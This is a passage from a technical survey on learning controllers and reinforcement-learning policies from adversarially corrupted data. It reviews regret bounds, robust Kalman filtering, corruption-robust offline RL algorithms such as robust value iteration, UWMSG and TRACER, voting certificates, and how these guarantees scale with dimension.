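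Similar results exist for unknown plants. *Data-Driven Adversarial Online Control for Unknown Linear Systems* (2023) replaces the model with a Hankel matrix of stored data and uses it to recover each disturbance. The regret is of order √T if the stored trajectory is clean and persistently exciting of order L + 2n, where L is the window length. The adversary may disturb the plant during operation but must not have corrupted the stored trajectory.

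*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) solves a one-state case exactly. The coefficient that multiplies the state is unknown but lies between −Δ and Δ, the disturbance is at most 1 in magnitude, and the state starts at zero. The smallest bound that any controller can guarantee on the state's magnitude is 1 + Δ. The optimal controller achieves this without adding test signals. It keeps the interval of coefficients consistent with every reading so far and cancels the dynamics as if the midpoint were the true coefficient. A transition from state x confines the coefficient to a window of width 2/|x|, so transitions from states far from zero give the most information about it.

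One false reading can break this method. Suppose the data so far place the coefficient between 0.7 and 0.9, and the true value is 0.8. From state 5, the controller applies −4, so the next state lies between −1 and 1. If the sensor reports 3, the transition implies a coefficient between 1.2 and 1.6, and no value fits all the data. A report of 1.4 causes a less obvious error. It leaves the interval from 0.88 to 0.90, which excludes the true value, and later data cannot correct the error because the interval can only shrink.

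### Regret when the model error does not vanish

Suppose an adversary cannot destabilise the loop but can keep the model error from falling below some level e. Certainty equivalence then adds regret proportional to e² at every step, so the total regret contains a term that grows like e²T. The nearest proved case, which has no adversary, is in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024). It assumes that the learner describes the plant as a weighted sum of known basis matrices and that the basis is slightly wrong, so no choice of weights reproduces the true plant, however long the learner observes it.

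Their algorithm works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before.

1. The learner runs the current controller for an epoch, with a random test signal if the data need one.
2. It fits the weights by least squares.
3. It computes the LQR controller for the fitted model and uses it in the next epoch.

When a plant's own noise makes the data informative, no test signal is needed. The squared model error in an epoch of length τ is then of order 1/τ + e², and multiplying by τ gives an excess cost of order 1 + e²τ for the epoch. Over about log T epochs, the first term adds up to order log T and the second to order e²T. Lee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total excess cost of log²T + δ²T, up to constants, where δ measures the distance between the assumed basis and the correct one.

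If the learner has to add test signals, the bound becomes √T log T + √δ T. The linear term is larger in this case because the algorithm keeps the variance of the test signal at or above a multiple of √δ, and the signal worsens control performance at every step.

As a rough illustration, suppose that learning on clean data gives a regret of √T for the plant with coefficient 1.1 from the section on control cost. A lasting model error of 0.066 adds regret of 0.011 per step, which accumulates to more than √T after about 8,000 steps. An error of 0.236 adds 0.159 per step and reaches that point after about 40 steps. Since the regret added per step is proportional to e², where e is the model error, the number of steps to the crossing is proportional to 1/e⁴, so halving the error multiplies it by 16. Lee and colleagues observed such a crossing in simulations of a pole balanced on a cart. When they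 learned the basis from five related systems, regret was at first much lower than for learning from scratch, but it became higher as T grew.

A loop can be stable even if its regret has a linear term. For time-invariant plants and controllers, *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) proves that regret grows linearly if and only if the closed loop is stable. Regret grows faster in an unstable loop.

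The analogy with corruption is limited because a learner with a wrong basis can also estimate A and B from scratch and switch to that estimate once it is more accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest that this might remove the linear term, but an adversary who falsifies the readings corrupts this estimate too. The algorithm also abandons learning for good and returns to its initial stabilising controller if the state ever exceeds a preset limit. This safeguard does little harm on clean data, but a single large false reading is enough to trigger it.

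### A single system with a poisoned database

No published regret bound appears to cover a single system in which the adversary may falsify a fixed share of the readings by any amount. Chekan and Langbort give the closest analysis. Their adversary alters the learner's database but not the live measurements, so the controller always acts on the correct current state while the estimator works with altered past states. The adversary may shift every stored state except the newest, but each shift has size at most Λ.

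The controller that Chekan and Langbort attack is optimistic. It computes a confidence region around the least-squares estimate, picks the plant in this region with the lowest optimal cost, and applies the best controller for that plant. On clean data, its regret is of order √T. Under attack, the region may no longer contain the true plant, so they enlarge it by an amount that depends on Λ, which the designer has to know.

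It is unclear how useful this guarantee is. The paper describes the regret as linear in one place and sublinear in another, but in its formulas the radius of the enlarged region contains a term proportional to ΛT, which the regret bound multiplies by √T. For constant Λ, the bound therefore grows at least like T^1.5, which is faster than the linear regret of any fixed stabilising controller.

The simulation used a one-state plant with both coefficients equal to 0.001, so the state was almost pure noise. Over 8,000 steps, the unmodified algorithm's regret appeared to grow linearly under attack, while the corrected version's estimates stayed close to the true values. Because the plant's state barely depends on its previous value, the simulation cannot show whether a corrupted estimate would destabilise the loop.

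### Several systems that share their estimates

Stronger guarantees exist when many similar systems learn together and most of them send uncorrupted updates. Fallah and colleagues consider a fleet, such as drones or robots, in which each system runs its own plant and sends model updates to a trusted server, but some systems send arbitrary updates. The systems fall into clusters with similar dynamics, and nobody knows in advance which cluster each system belongs to.

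1. Each system starts with a controller that stabilises its plant. It runs the current controller for an epoch and adds a random test signal.
2. It checks which of the server's cluster models best predicts its own data, and joins that cluster.
3. It computes how the cluster model should change to fit its data and sends this correction to the server.
4. The server combines the corrections within each cluster by a resilient rule, such as a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each entry before averaging. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model settles.
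5. Each system computes the LQR controller for its estimated model. The next epoch is twice as long.

As before, the coefficient λₐ limits how far dishonest participants can pull the combined correction away from the honest average, and every cluster needs an honest majority. The initial models must also be accurate enough to tell the clusters apart, with an error below half the smallest distance between two clusters.

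Let m_h be the number of honest systems in a cluster, h the largest difference between their true models, m the number of inputs and τ₁ the length of the first epoch. The expected regret of an honest system is then at most

Ω₁ √(n m² T (1/m_h + λₐ² n)) + Ω₂ (log T)² + Ω₃ T exp(−κ √(τ₁ (1/m_h + λₐ² n))) + Ω₄ (1 + λₐ)² h² T

where κ and the Ω factors depend on the plants and the noise, and Ω₁ also contains a logarithm of T.

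The first term is the regret from learning. A system on its own has regret of order √(n m² T), so the factor √(1/m_h + λₐ² n) measures how much it gains by cooperating. The second term comes from the first epoch, before the system has learned anything.

The third term covers systems that join the wrong cluster. It is linear in T but shrinks exponentially as τ₁, the length of the first epoch, increases. To keep the term below √T, τ₁ must grow like (log T)². A larger honest cluster needs a longer first epoch because the algorithm uses weaker test signals when more systems share the work.

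The last term is the e²T effect again, because the model error from real differences between the honest plants adds to the cost at every step.

In a cluster with 18 honest and 2 dishonest systems, the coefficient λₐ of a trimmed mean is of the order of the ratio of dishonest to honest systems, 0.11. Fallah and colleagues summarise the first term informally as 1/√m_h + λₐ, which is 0.24 + 0.11 = 0.35, compared with 1 for a system that learns alone. This summary omits the number of states. The factor in the full theorem is 0.26 for one state and 0.42 for ten. Above 76 states it exceeds 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any benefit from cooperation. These figures ignore constants.

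The choice of resilient rule also matters. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the corrections, has a λₐ of constant order, which does not shrink as the share of dishonest systems falls. With λₐ = 1, the factor is above 1 even for a single state. In simulations with unicycle robots, however, the geometric median also converged, with only slightly higher regret than the trimmed mean, so the bound seems pessimistic. Regret in these simulations stayed sublinear with 10%, 20% and 30% dishonest systems.

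The theorem's guarantee covers false messages sent to the server, but not false sensor readings within an honest system. Each honest system fits its own data by least squares, so one with a compromised sensor effectively becomes a dishonest participant. If 1% of every system's readings were false, there might be no honest participants left. Fallah and colleagues also assume that adversaries don't lie about their cluster. Without that assumption, in a fleet of ten clusters with 18 honest and 2 dishonest systems each, all 20 dishonest systems could join the same cluster and outnumber its honest members, although they make up only a tenth of the fleet.

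### Filtering false readings when the plant is known

A controller needs a state estimate that doesn't depend on any single reading, so that an arbitrary reading can't reach the actuator. The standard estimator, the Kalman filter, predicts the state from the model, compares the prediction with the new output and corrects the prediction by a fixed fraction of the difference. For the plant with coefficient 0.8 and process and sensor noise of variance 1, this fraction settles at 0.58. A reading that is wrong by 30 then moves the estimate by about 17. The resulting error shrinks by two thirds at each later step, but it can be arbitrarily large at first because the correction grows in proportion to the error in the reading.

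Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, replace this filter with one that tolerates a constant share of false readings. The plant has no control input, and the sensors report

y(t) = C x(t) + noise

The learner knows A, C and the noise levels, and both kinds of noise are Gaussian. At each step, the adversary gains control of the reading with probability ε < 1/2, independently of the other steps. It can give the readings it controls any values and can coordinate them.

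Even on clean data the true trajectory remains uncertain, so Chen, Koehler and colleagues compare their estimate with that of an oracle, a Kalman smoother that knows which readings are clean and uses only those. Write σ_v² for the variance of the sensor noise and σ_w² for that of the process noise. The loss of an estimated trajectory x̂ is, apart from a term for the initial state,

(1/T) [ Σ over clean times ‖y(t) − C x̂(t)‖²/σ_v² + Σ over all times ‖x̂(t+1) − A x̂(t)‖²/σ_w² ]

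The first sum penalises disagreement with the clean readings, and the second penalises motion that the model does not explain. The oracle minimises this loss directly. The learner doesn't know the clean times, so it has to search for them and the trajectory together. This makes the problem non-convex because each unknown label (clean or false) multiplies an unknown state.

The algorithm uses sum-of-squares relaxation to replace the search with a convex problem. The relaxation treats products of unknowns as new variables and constrains them to behave like real products. The algorithm first finds a band that contains the true trajectory with high probability, then solves a refined problem to get close to the oracle. It runs in polynomial time.

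For stable, observable plants with q outputs, the loss exceeds the oracle's by at most

C₀ ε log(1/ε) (q + n (σ_w²/σ_v²) log log T)

plus a term that vanishes as T grows. C₀ depends on the plant and only logarithmically on n. The size of the false readings does not appear. The factor log log T is about 2.6 for a million steps, so the length of the record hardly matters. The guarantee also covers plants that never forget, such as a random walk. For plants that forget quickly, a simpler truncated Kalman filter is enough.

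This result needs all past and future readings. A second version uses only the readings so far, which are all a controller has, and its bound contains log T instead of log log T.

The random timing is essential because it makes long runs of false readings unlikely. At ε = 0.4, the chance that ten given consecutive readings are all false is about 0.0001. If the adversary could choose the times, it could falsify one long run of readings, and Chen, Koehler and colleagues show that no comparable guarantee is then possible. Yang, Murguia and colleagues (2019), in *An Unknown Input Multi-Observer Approach for Estimation and Control under Adversarial Attacks*, consider an adversary that permanently controls a few sensors and actuators. They use a bank of observers to recover the state under attacks of any size, provided the remaining sensors and actuators are sufficiently redundant. They also assume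 a known model.

Control is easier when the model is known, because the controller can subtract the effect of its past inputs from the readings and filter what remains. The filter's error then acts on the loop like an extra disturbance whose average squared size is bounded, and if the loop is stable, this adds a bounded amount to the control cost. Arbitrarily large readings at random times would therefore no longer cause arbitrarily large inputs, although the theorem requires the plant to be stable without control.

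Learning from outputs is harder because the filter needs A and C to decide which readings are implausible, while the learner needs reliable readings to estimate A and C. Starting from a rough model may not work, because a wrong model can make uncorrupted readings look implausible, and discarding them makes the next estimate worse. The unknown matrices also multiply the unknown states in the loss, so the relaxation would have to handle additional products.

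Even a good filter's error does not vanish as T grows, because each state has only a few informative readings. If a learner regressed filtered states on earlier filtered states, the noise in the regressors would bias least squares however long the record is. Kim and Lavaei's guarantees for learning from outputs, which rest on ℓ1-norm identification, avoid this problem by relating outputs directly to known inputs. However, their setting assumes that the adversary disturbs the plant and leaves the sensor readings uncorrupted.

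## Learning policies from corrupted logs and episodes

Reinforcement learning handles plants that no linear model describes well. The designer assigns a reward to each step instead of a cost, and the computer learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. In offline reinforcement learning, the computer learns the policy entirely from a stored log. If part of the log is false, the unavoidable loss can grow with the number of features that describe the plant. With some logs, a learner that does not know what fraction of the log is corrupted cannot learn a good policy.

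### Decision processes, features and coverage

The standard model is the Markov decision process. In state x the learner takes action a, receives a reward, and moves to a random next state whose distribution depends only on x and a. An episode lasts H steps. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over an episode, and its suboptimality gap is how far this value falls below the best policy's. If the expected reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the gap is at most H.

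Most theorems assume a linear Markov decision process, or linear MDP. A known function φ maps each state-action pair (x, a) to d numbers, called features, and both the expected reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of these features. The expected reward plus the expected value of the next state is then also linear in φ(x, a), so the learner can estimate it by linear regression. If there are few states and actions, each pair can have its own feature, and d is the number of pairs.

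A linear plant with Gaussian noise is not a linear MDP, although both are called linear. Its next-state density is a Gaussian centred on A x + B u, and no finite set of features can express all such densities as weighted sums. The theorems below therefore do not apply directly to the linear plants of the earlier sections.

A log provides information only about the situations it contains, and coverage measures how well it represents the relevant ones. Full coverage requires the average of φφᵀ over the log to have smallest eigenvalue at least ξ > 0, a condition similar to persistent excitation. With one feature per state-action pair, every pair must make up at least a fraction ξ of the log. If feature vectors have length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, where d is their dimension.

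Partial coverage requires only that the log contain the situations that one good policy encounters. If that policy spends 30% of its time in a state-action pair that makes up 3% of the log, the ratio of the two shares is 10. The relative condition number κ is the largest such ratio over all pairs, or its equivalent for general features.

### Why the loss grows with the number of features

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider strong contamination of N independent transitions, each recorded as a state, action, reward and next state. They prove that no algorithm can reliably achieve a gap below order dHε on every linear MDP, however large N is.

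The adversary can distort the estimated reward of one state-action pair by concentrating its false records there. Suppose a log of 10,000 records contains 20 state-action pairs, 500 times each, and rewards are 0 or 1. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can alter 100 records. If it alters only records of one pair, it controls 20% of that pair's records. If the pair's true average reward is 0.4, changing 100 zeros to ones raises the recorded average to 0.6.

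If another action in the same state has an average reward of 0.5, the learner cannot tell whether the first action is better (0.6, no tampering) or worse (0.4, tampering). Whichever action it picks, it loses 0.1 per step in one of the two cases. This loss equals dε/2, so if the learner faces the same choice at each of the H steps, it loses dHε/2 in total. With 100 pairs instead of 20, each pair would have only 100 records, and the adversary could rewrite all the records for one pair.

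A good robust estimator of a mean avoids this growth with dimension because every record contains information about every coordinate, whereas here each record contains information about only one of the d averages. The lower bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and plans its attack without seeing the log, and even if the learner chooses in advance how often each pair appears in the log.

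### Robust least-squares value iteration

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It works backwards from the end of the episode.

1. Split the records at random into H groups, one for each step. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. For each record in the last group, add the recorded reward to the estimated value of the recorded next state.
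3. Regress these sums on the features φ(x, a) with a robust regression method.
4. Subtract a penalty from the predictions if the log lacks full coverage, and clip the results to the range that the remaining rewards allow.
5. At this step, the policy takes the action with the highest result, which becomes the estimated value of the state. Move back one step and repeat from step 2 with the next group.

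The split keeps the value estimates from later steps independent of the records in the current regression.

Under full coverage the penalty is zero. If σ is the scale of the reward noise, the gap that remains with unlimited data is at most of order (σ + H)H²ε/ξ. When the noise is moderate and coverage is the best possible, with ξ of order 1/d, this bound is of order H³dε. It matches the lower limit in d and ε but exceeds it by a factor of H², which is 100 for ten-step episodes. The guarantee gives no useful bound once ε exceeds ξ, because the adversary can then control all the data in the least covered direction.

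The gap grows in proportion to the regression error, whereas in LQR the extra cost grows with the square of the error. A small model error in LQR changes the input only slightly, but here it can make the policy switch to a different action.

With only partial coverage, the algorithm needs the penalty to avoid actions that look good because of a few unreliable records. Apart from constants and terms that do not depend on ε, the penalty is

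H√ε · √(φ(x, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(x, a))

where Λ is roughly the matrix of average products φφᵀ in the log. With one feature per pair, this is H√(ε divided by the pair's share of the log). At ε = 0.01, the penalty is 0.2H for a pair that makes up a quarter of the log. For a pair that makes up 1%, it is H, as much as a whole episode could earn, so the policy avoids that pair.

For moderate noise, the remaining gap to any policy with relative condition number κ is then of order H²d√(κε). This policy need not be optimal, so the learner can still compete with an ordinary policy that the log covers well.

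The dependence on √ε may be an artefact of the penalty. An older penalty proportional to ε is smaller when coverage is good. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in a simulation with three features, a million records and ε = 0.01. Under good coverage, the older penalty stayed close to the largest error the adversary could cause, but it grew rapidly as one direction disappeared from the data. The new penalty was looser under good coverage but remained bounded, and neither was tight at every level of coverage.

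### Why the learner has to know the corrupted share

The penalty contains ε, so the learner must know ε or a good upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement under partial coverage.

Suppose a log of 10,000 one-step records contains two actions. Action 1 appears 100 times, always with reward 1. Action 2 appears 9,900 times, with an average reward of 0.5. There are two possible explanations:

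- The log is clean, and action 1 always gives 1.
- Action 1 always gives 0, and an adversary with 1% of the records changed all 100 of its rewards.

An algorithm that, given enough data, finds the best policy on every clean log must choose action 1. If the second explanation is true, this choice loses 0.5 per episode, half of the reward range.

This loss can occur even when the log covers the best action well. Under the second explanation, the best action is action 2, which makes up 99% of the log, so κ is about 1.01. A learner that knew ε = 0.01 would penalize action 1 by 1 and action 2 by about 0.1, so it would correctly choose action 2. If the log was clean, this choice would also lose 0.5, but the best action would then have κ = 100, and a bound of order √(κε) = 1 would give no useful guarantee. Knowing ε lets the learner determine how much evidence it may ignore, but not which explanation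 is true.

The full-coverage algorithm does not need the value of ε if its regression method does not. This is consistent with the example because ξ is only 0.01 there, so ε/ξ equals 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. A learner that could still run the plant could avoid the problem by trying action 1 until that action made up half the data. An adversary controlling 1% of the records could then no longer hide the action's true reward.

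### A budget for the total size of the changes

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) limit the total size of the changes instead of their number. At each logged step, they measure how far the adversary has shifted the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state. The budget ζ is the sum of these shifts over all steps of all n_log episodes. They scale rewards so that each episode's total reward is at most 1.

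Their adversary acts while the data are being collected. It can change a reward or a next state, and the episode then continues from there, so the setting is closer to a disturbance attack than to editing a finished log. The adversary cannot falsify the state and action from which a step starts.

An example with 10,000 one-step episodes shows how the two budgets differ. There are two actions, each logged 5,000 times, and true rewards are 0 or 1. Here d = 2, so the bounds are 2ε and 2ζ/n_log, up to constants.

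| Tampering | Share ε | Budget ζ | Bound from ε | Bound from ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rewards raised from 0 to 1 | 1% | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All 10,000 rewards shifted by 0.01 | 100% | 100 | None | 0.02 |
| One reward raised from 0 to 1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

Limiting the share of corrupted records makes sense when an adversary can write anything into a few of them. If every record may be slightly wrong, for example because a sensor is slightly miscalibrated, it makes more sense to limit the total size of the errors.

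### Weighting records by their uncertainty

Under ordinary least squares, corruption adds a term of order √ζ to the uncertainty of the fit. Ye and colleagues reduce it by dividing each record's squared error by

σ² = max(1, u/α)

where α is a tuning constant and u measures how unusual the record is compared with the rest of the log. For linear features, u is √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with Λ now the weighted sum of the products φφᵀ, and 1/u² is the effective number of records in that direction. The records with the most leverage over the fit thus get the least weight, whether they are true or false.

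With one feature per pair and α = 0.1, pairs with at least 100 records keep their full weight. A pair with 25 records has σ² = 4, so its records together count as 6.25. All 25 lose the same weight, so their average does not change, but the learner becomes more pessimistic about it. The part of the learner's penalty that accounts for corruption is ζ/25, the most that a total change of ζ can shift an average of 25 records. When pairs share features, the weights also change the fit.

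Each weight depends on all the others through Λ, so the algorithm starts with σ² = 1 for every record and recomputes the weights until none changes by more than a factor of two, which is provably accurate enough. It then runs pessimistic value iteration with the weighted regression.

For linear MDPs with the best possible full coverage, the gap is at most of order

H d^(3/2)/√n_log + dζ/n_log

apart from logarithms. Ye and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve the second term, even if it knows ζ. A budget of up to about √n_log does not change the order of the gap, and the gap still vanishes as long as ζ grows more slowly than n_log. If the adversary corrupts a fixed share of the records by a fixed amount, ζ grows in proportion to n_log and a floor of order dε remains, up to factors of H. A more general version of the theorem requires the log to cover only the optimal policy, but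 its coverage coefficient depends on the weights.

Setting α requires knowing ζ. Ye and colleagues also suggest an α of order 1/√n_log. Work on online learning supports this choice for budgets up to about √n_log. This is consistent with the impossibility result, because such a budget is a vanishing share of the log as the log grows.

A neural-network version, UWMSG, was tested on logs from three simulated robots. UWMSG trains ten networks to predict the value of each action and gives less weight to records on which the networks disagree. MSG is the same method without this weighting, and EDAC and SAC-N are other offline methods.

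| Corruption, Halfcheetah robot | UWMSG | MSG | EDAC | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 7,300 | 4,340 | 7,128 | 7,358 |
| Random dynamics | 1,425 | 213 | −12 | −66 |
| Adversarial rewards | 1,017 | 243 | −127 | −56 |
| Adversarial dynamics | 4,144 | −87 | 374 | −247 |
| Average over all three robots | 2,213 | 1,084 | 630 | 607 |

The weights improved the average return in all twelve combinations of robot and corruption, and doubled it overall. But the results varied widely between runs. Under random dynamics, the standard deviation over ten runs was 1,660, more than the average return of 1,425. On this robot, UWMSG's return under adversarial rewards was still only about a seventh of its return under random rewards.

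### When only a few features matter

A bound proportional to the number of features, d, is useless when a log has more features than episodes. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assume that only k of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner does not know which. The adversary can rewrite a share ε of whole trajectories. Every feature lies between −1 and 1, so ξ need not shrink as d grows. For example, ξ is 1 if each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability.

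Under full coverage, value iteration works with a robust regression method that looks for sparse solutions. The gap is of order

H³k log(d)/(ξ√n_log) + H³k√ε/ξ

so the number of episodes needed grows with k and only logarithmically with d. The saving in the corruption term is less certain. With the same scaling of features, Tran and colleagues put the earlier bound of Zhang and colleagues at order √d ε/ξ, apart from powers of H. For d = 10,000 and k = 5, √d ε is 1 at ε = 0.01, compared with 0.5 for k√ε. At ε = 0.0001, however, √d ε is 0.01 and k√ε is 0.05, so the sparse bound is worse. It has the smaller corruption term only when ε exceeds k²/d. Tran and colleagues suspect that better sparse regression could improve it.

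Under partial coverage, value iteration needs a penalty that is large enough at every state-action pair. The error could involve any set of 2k features, so the algorithm must assume the worst set at each pair separately, which inflates the penalty. Suppose that k = 5 and that there are 10,000 features, each equal to 1 in a random 1% of situations and 0 otherwise. In a given situation, a fixed set of ten features has 0.1 active features on average. But about 100 of the 10,000 features are active, so a set chosen separately for each situation nearly always has ten active features. This makes the penalty about ten times larger than it would be for a fixed set. In the paper's own example, each feature is active half the time and the square of the penalty only doubles, so how much larger the penalty gets depends on the features.

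Tran and colleagues avoid this problem with an actor-critic method, which fixes a policy before evaluating it.

1. The actor starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.
2. The critic runs the robust sparse regressions for this policy. Among all weight vectors with at most k nonzero entries that are close enough to the regression results, it picks those that give the policy the lowest value at the initial state.
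3. The actor multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × the critic's estimate for it), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The critic has to underestimate only the total value of the current policy. In value iteration, every estimate must be pessimistic because the policy favors actions whose values are overestimated.

With the most accurate regression method, the remaining gap is of order H³√(κkε). Under the same scaling, the earlier bound is H³√(κdε), so sparsity replaces d with k. For d = 10,000 and k = 5, this makes the bound about 45 times smaller. The error from limited data falls only as n_log^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes.

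This regression method searches over sets of features, which is too slow for large problems. A faster method raises the gap to order H³√(κk) ε^(1/4). Even with the faster method, limiting the critic to k nonzero entries creates an optimisation problem for which Tran and colleagues know no polynomial-time algorithm. Removing the limit brings back the factor √d. So under partial coverage, the theorem shows that the data contain enough information, but not that a computer can extract it in reasonable time. The critic also uses ε to decide which weight vectors are close enough.

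### Policy gradients with corrupted episodes

A learner that can run the plant collects new episodes with each version of its policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), who later proved the dHε limit, studied this case in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*. Their adversary watches the learning process and can replace any reward or next state in at most a fraction ε of the episodes. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, so the total reward is at most about 1/(1 − γ).

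Zhang and colleagues first prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below ε/(2(1 − γ)). In the proof, one action leads with probability 1/2 to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and otherwise to a state that gives no reward. For the other action, this probability is either (1 − ε)/2 or (1 + ε)/2. The adversary can make the lower probability look like the higher one by changing the outcome in a fraction ε of the episodes. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the two probabilities are 0.495 and 0.505, and choosing the wrong action lowers the expected return by 0.5 out of a possible 100. This limit does not grow with d, but they do not know whether any algorithm can reach it.

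Natural policy gradient, a standard method, repeats three steps. It first runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and records the total reward that follows a sampled state and action. It then fits these totals by least squares as a linear function of the features. Finally, it shifts probability towards actions with higher fitted values, using the same exponential rule as the actor above.

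If false rewards must also lie between 0 and 1, this method is robust without modification. Its gap is at most of order

W√(|A|κε/(1 − γ)³)

where |A| is the number of actions and W is a cap on the length of the fitted weight vector. Least squares has a breakdown point of zero in general, but here the features, the rewards and the weights are all bounded. A share ε of false episodes can therefore raise the squared prediction error only by order ε. The gap is proportional to the square root of that error.

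Least squares fails if false rewards can be arbitrarily large. The filtered version replaces it with SEVER, which repeatedly refits the weights and applies the variance filter described earlier to each record's influence on them. The squared prediction error is then of order √ε, so the gap is of order ε^(1/4).

| Setting | Order in ε | At ε = 0.01 | Reduction in ε needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
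| Lower limit | ε | 0.01 | 2 times |
| Natural policy gradient, bounded rewards | √ε | 0.10 | 4 times |
| Filtered policy gradient, unbounded rewards | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 16 times |

Neither algorithm needs to know ε. Unlike an offline learner, both keep collecting data, and they start episodes from a distribution that already covers the best policy well, with a finite κ. Without such a distribution, the learner has to explore. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for that case is only of order d²ε^(1/7), and it again holds only for bounded rewards and when the learner knows ε. At ε = 0.01, ε^(1/7) is already 0.52 before multiplying by d².

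### Filtering in simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on six robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They added it to TRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method with neural networks. The adversary controlled 1% of the episodes and multiplied every reward in them by −δ. They tried δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, kept the value that harmed each method most, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

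Ordinary TRPO failed completely under attack in all six tasks, and δ = 64 was the most harmful value in each. The filtered version performed about as well under attack as TRPO did on clean data. On the humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO still learned normally at δ = 1, 2 and 4, which agrees with the theorem on bounded rewards. The filter caught a larger share of the false episodes as δ grew.

In one run with δ = 100, TRPO taught a simulated cheetah to run backwards, while the filtered version taught it to run forwards. A rough calculation explains why. If all episodes earn similar rewards, multiplying the rewards of 1% of them by −δ multiplies the average by 0.99 − 0.01δ, which is negative when δ exceeds 99. At δ = 64 the factor is still 0.35, so TRPO probably failed there because the false episodes made its gradient estimates too noisy.

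The test does not show how the filter handles a careful adversary, because the attack it used is most visible when it is most harmful. The practical version also differs from the theory in that it always removes a fixed share of the data, 2ε by default, so the operator has to supply ε after all.

### Certificates for a particular log

The bounds so far hold for every log of a given type and contain unknown constants. A certificate is computed for one log and one policy, and is the number of records an adversary would have to change to alter what the policy does.

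One way to get such a number is to split the log into parts, train a separate policy on each, and let the policies vote. Suppose there are 50 parts, and in some state 34 policies vote to brake and 16 to accelerate. If the split does not depend on the contents of the trajectories, altering one trajectory affects only one part and so changes at most one vote. Eight changed votes would still leave braking ahead 26 to 24, but nine could produce a tie. The decision to brake is therefore certified against changes to any eight trajectories, however extreme.

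*COPA* (2022) introduced the first certification framework of this kind for offline reinforcement learning. For each of three rules for combining the policies, it certifies that the action in a given state stays the same and that the total reward stays above a computed bound. The reward bound is harder to certify, because one changed action leads to new states, where the vote may be closer.

Even if all 50 policies agree, a voting certificate covers changes to only 24 trajectories, or 0.24% of a log of 10,000. Splitting the log into more parts raises this maximum but leaves each policy less data to learn from. The certificate also guarantees only that the action would not change, not that it is a good one. In the earlier two-action log, every part would contain about two records of action 1, both with reward 1, so all 50 policies would vote for action 1. The certificate would cover 24 altered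 records, but the adversary in that example changed 100.

Adding noise to make training differentially private gives another type of certificate. Changing one trajectory then changes the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^η, so changing j trajectories changes it by a factor of at most e^(jη). If rewards cannot be negative, the expected reward is therefore at least e^(−jη) times its value on the clean log. With η = 0.05, this fraction is 61% for ten altered trajectories and about half for fourteen. A smaller η gives a stronger certificate but needs more noise, which makes the policy worse even when the log is clean.

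### Logs with several kinds of corruption

Practical methods use neural networks and try to handle corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states at once. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* that most earlier work dealt with only some of these.

RIQL, one method that covers all four, fits action values with the Huber loss. It trains several networks and uses a chosen quantile of their estimates, so one very inaccurate network has little effect. The policy then imitates the logged actions, with more weight on those that appear better than usual for their state. This keeps the policy close to the logged actions, including any false ones that appear valuable.

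Yang and colleagues argue that RIQL still struggles when several kinds of corruption occur together. Their method, TRACER, uses the logged states, actions and rewards to estimate a probability distribution for the value of each action. Corrupted records often make this distribution more spread out, so TRACER measures its entropy and gives less weight in training to records whose distributions have high entropy. They report that TRACER significantly outperforms several leading methods, both when one element of the log is corrupted and when several are.

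TRACER and UWMSG both treat uncertainty as a sign of possible corruption. However, true records of rare situations can also be uncertain, and false records can have low uncertainty. In the two-action log, all 100 false rewards equal 1, so their spread does not reveal the corruption. An adversary who knows the method can try to make the false records agree in the same way.

By 2026, the provable guarantees did not extend to these practical methods. Tran and colleagues still assume that the features are known in advance, whereas neural networks learn their features from the same log that the adversary may have altered.

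## How the guarantees weaken as systems grow

Nearly all of the guarantees so far depend on the number of states n, and some become useless at sizes common in engineering. A bound can grow with n because the plant is hard to learn even from clean data, because fast algorithms need more data than slow ones, or because the proof is loose. The cause matters to an operator because a better experiment may help if the plant is hard to learn, but it cannot tighten a loose proof.

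### Dimension in each guarantee

The table leaves out constants, most logarithms and all properties of the plant other than those shown. In the last row, d is the number of features and ε is the average size of the changes per episode.

| Guarantee | Adversary | Assumed structure | Tolerated corruption | Error floor | Data needed | What no method can improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering for a mean | Strong contamination | Independent Gaussian records, known variance | Small constant share | ε√log(1/ε) | n/ε² | Floor of order ε |
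| *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* | Strong contamination | Independent Gaussian states, unknown covariance | Small constant share | ε log(1/ε) | n²/ε² | Floor of order ε |
| Adil and colleagues | Strong contamination | The same, with condition number κ | 1/κ | √(εκ) | n/ε⁴ | Evidence only, for fast algorithms with far fewer than n² records |
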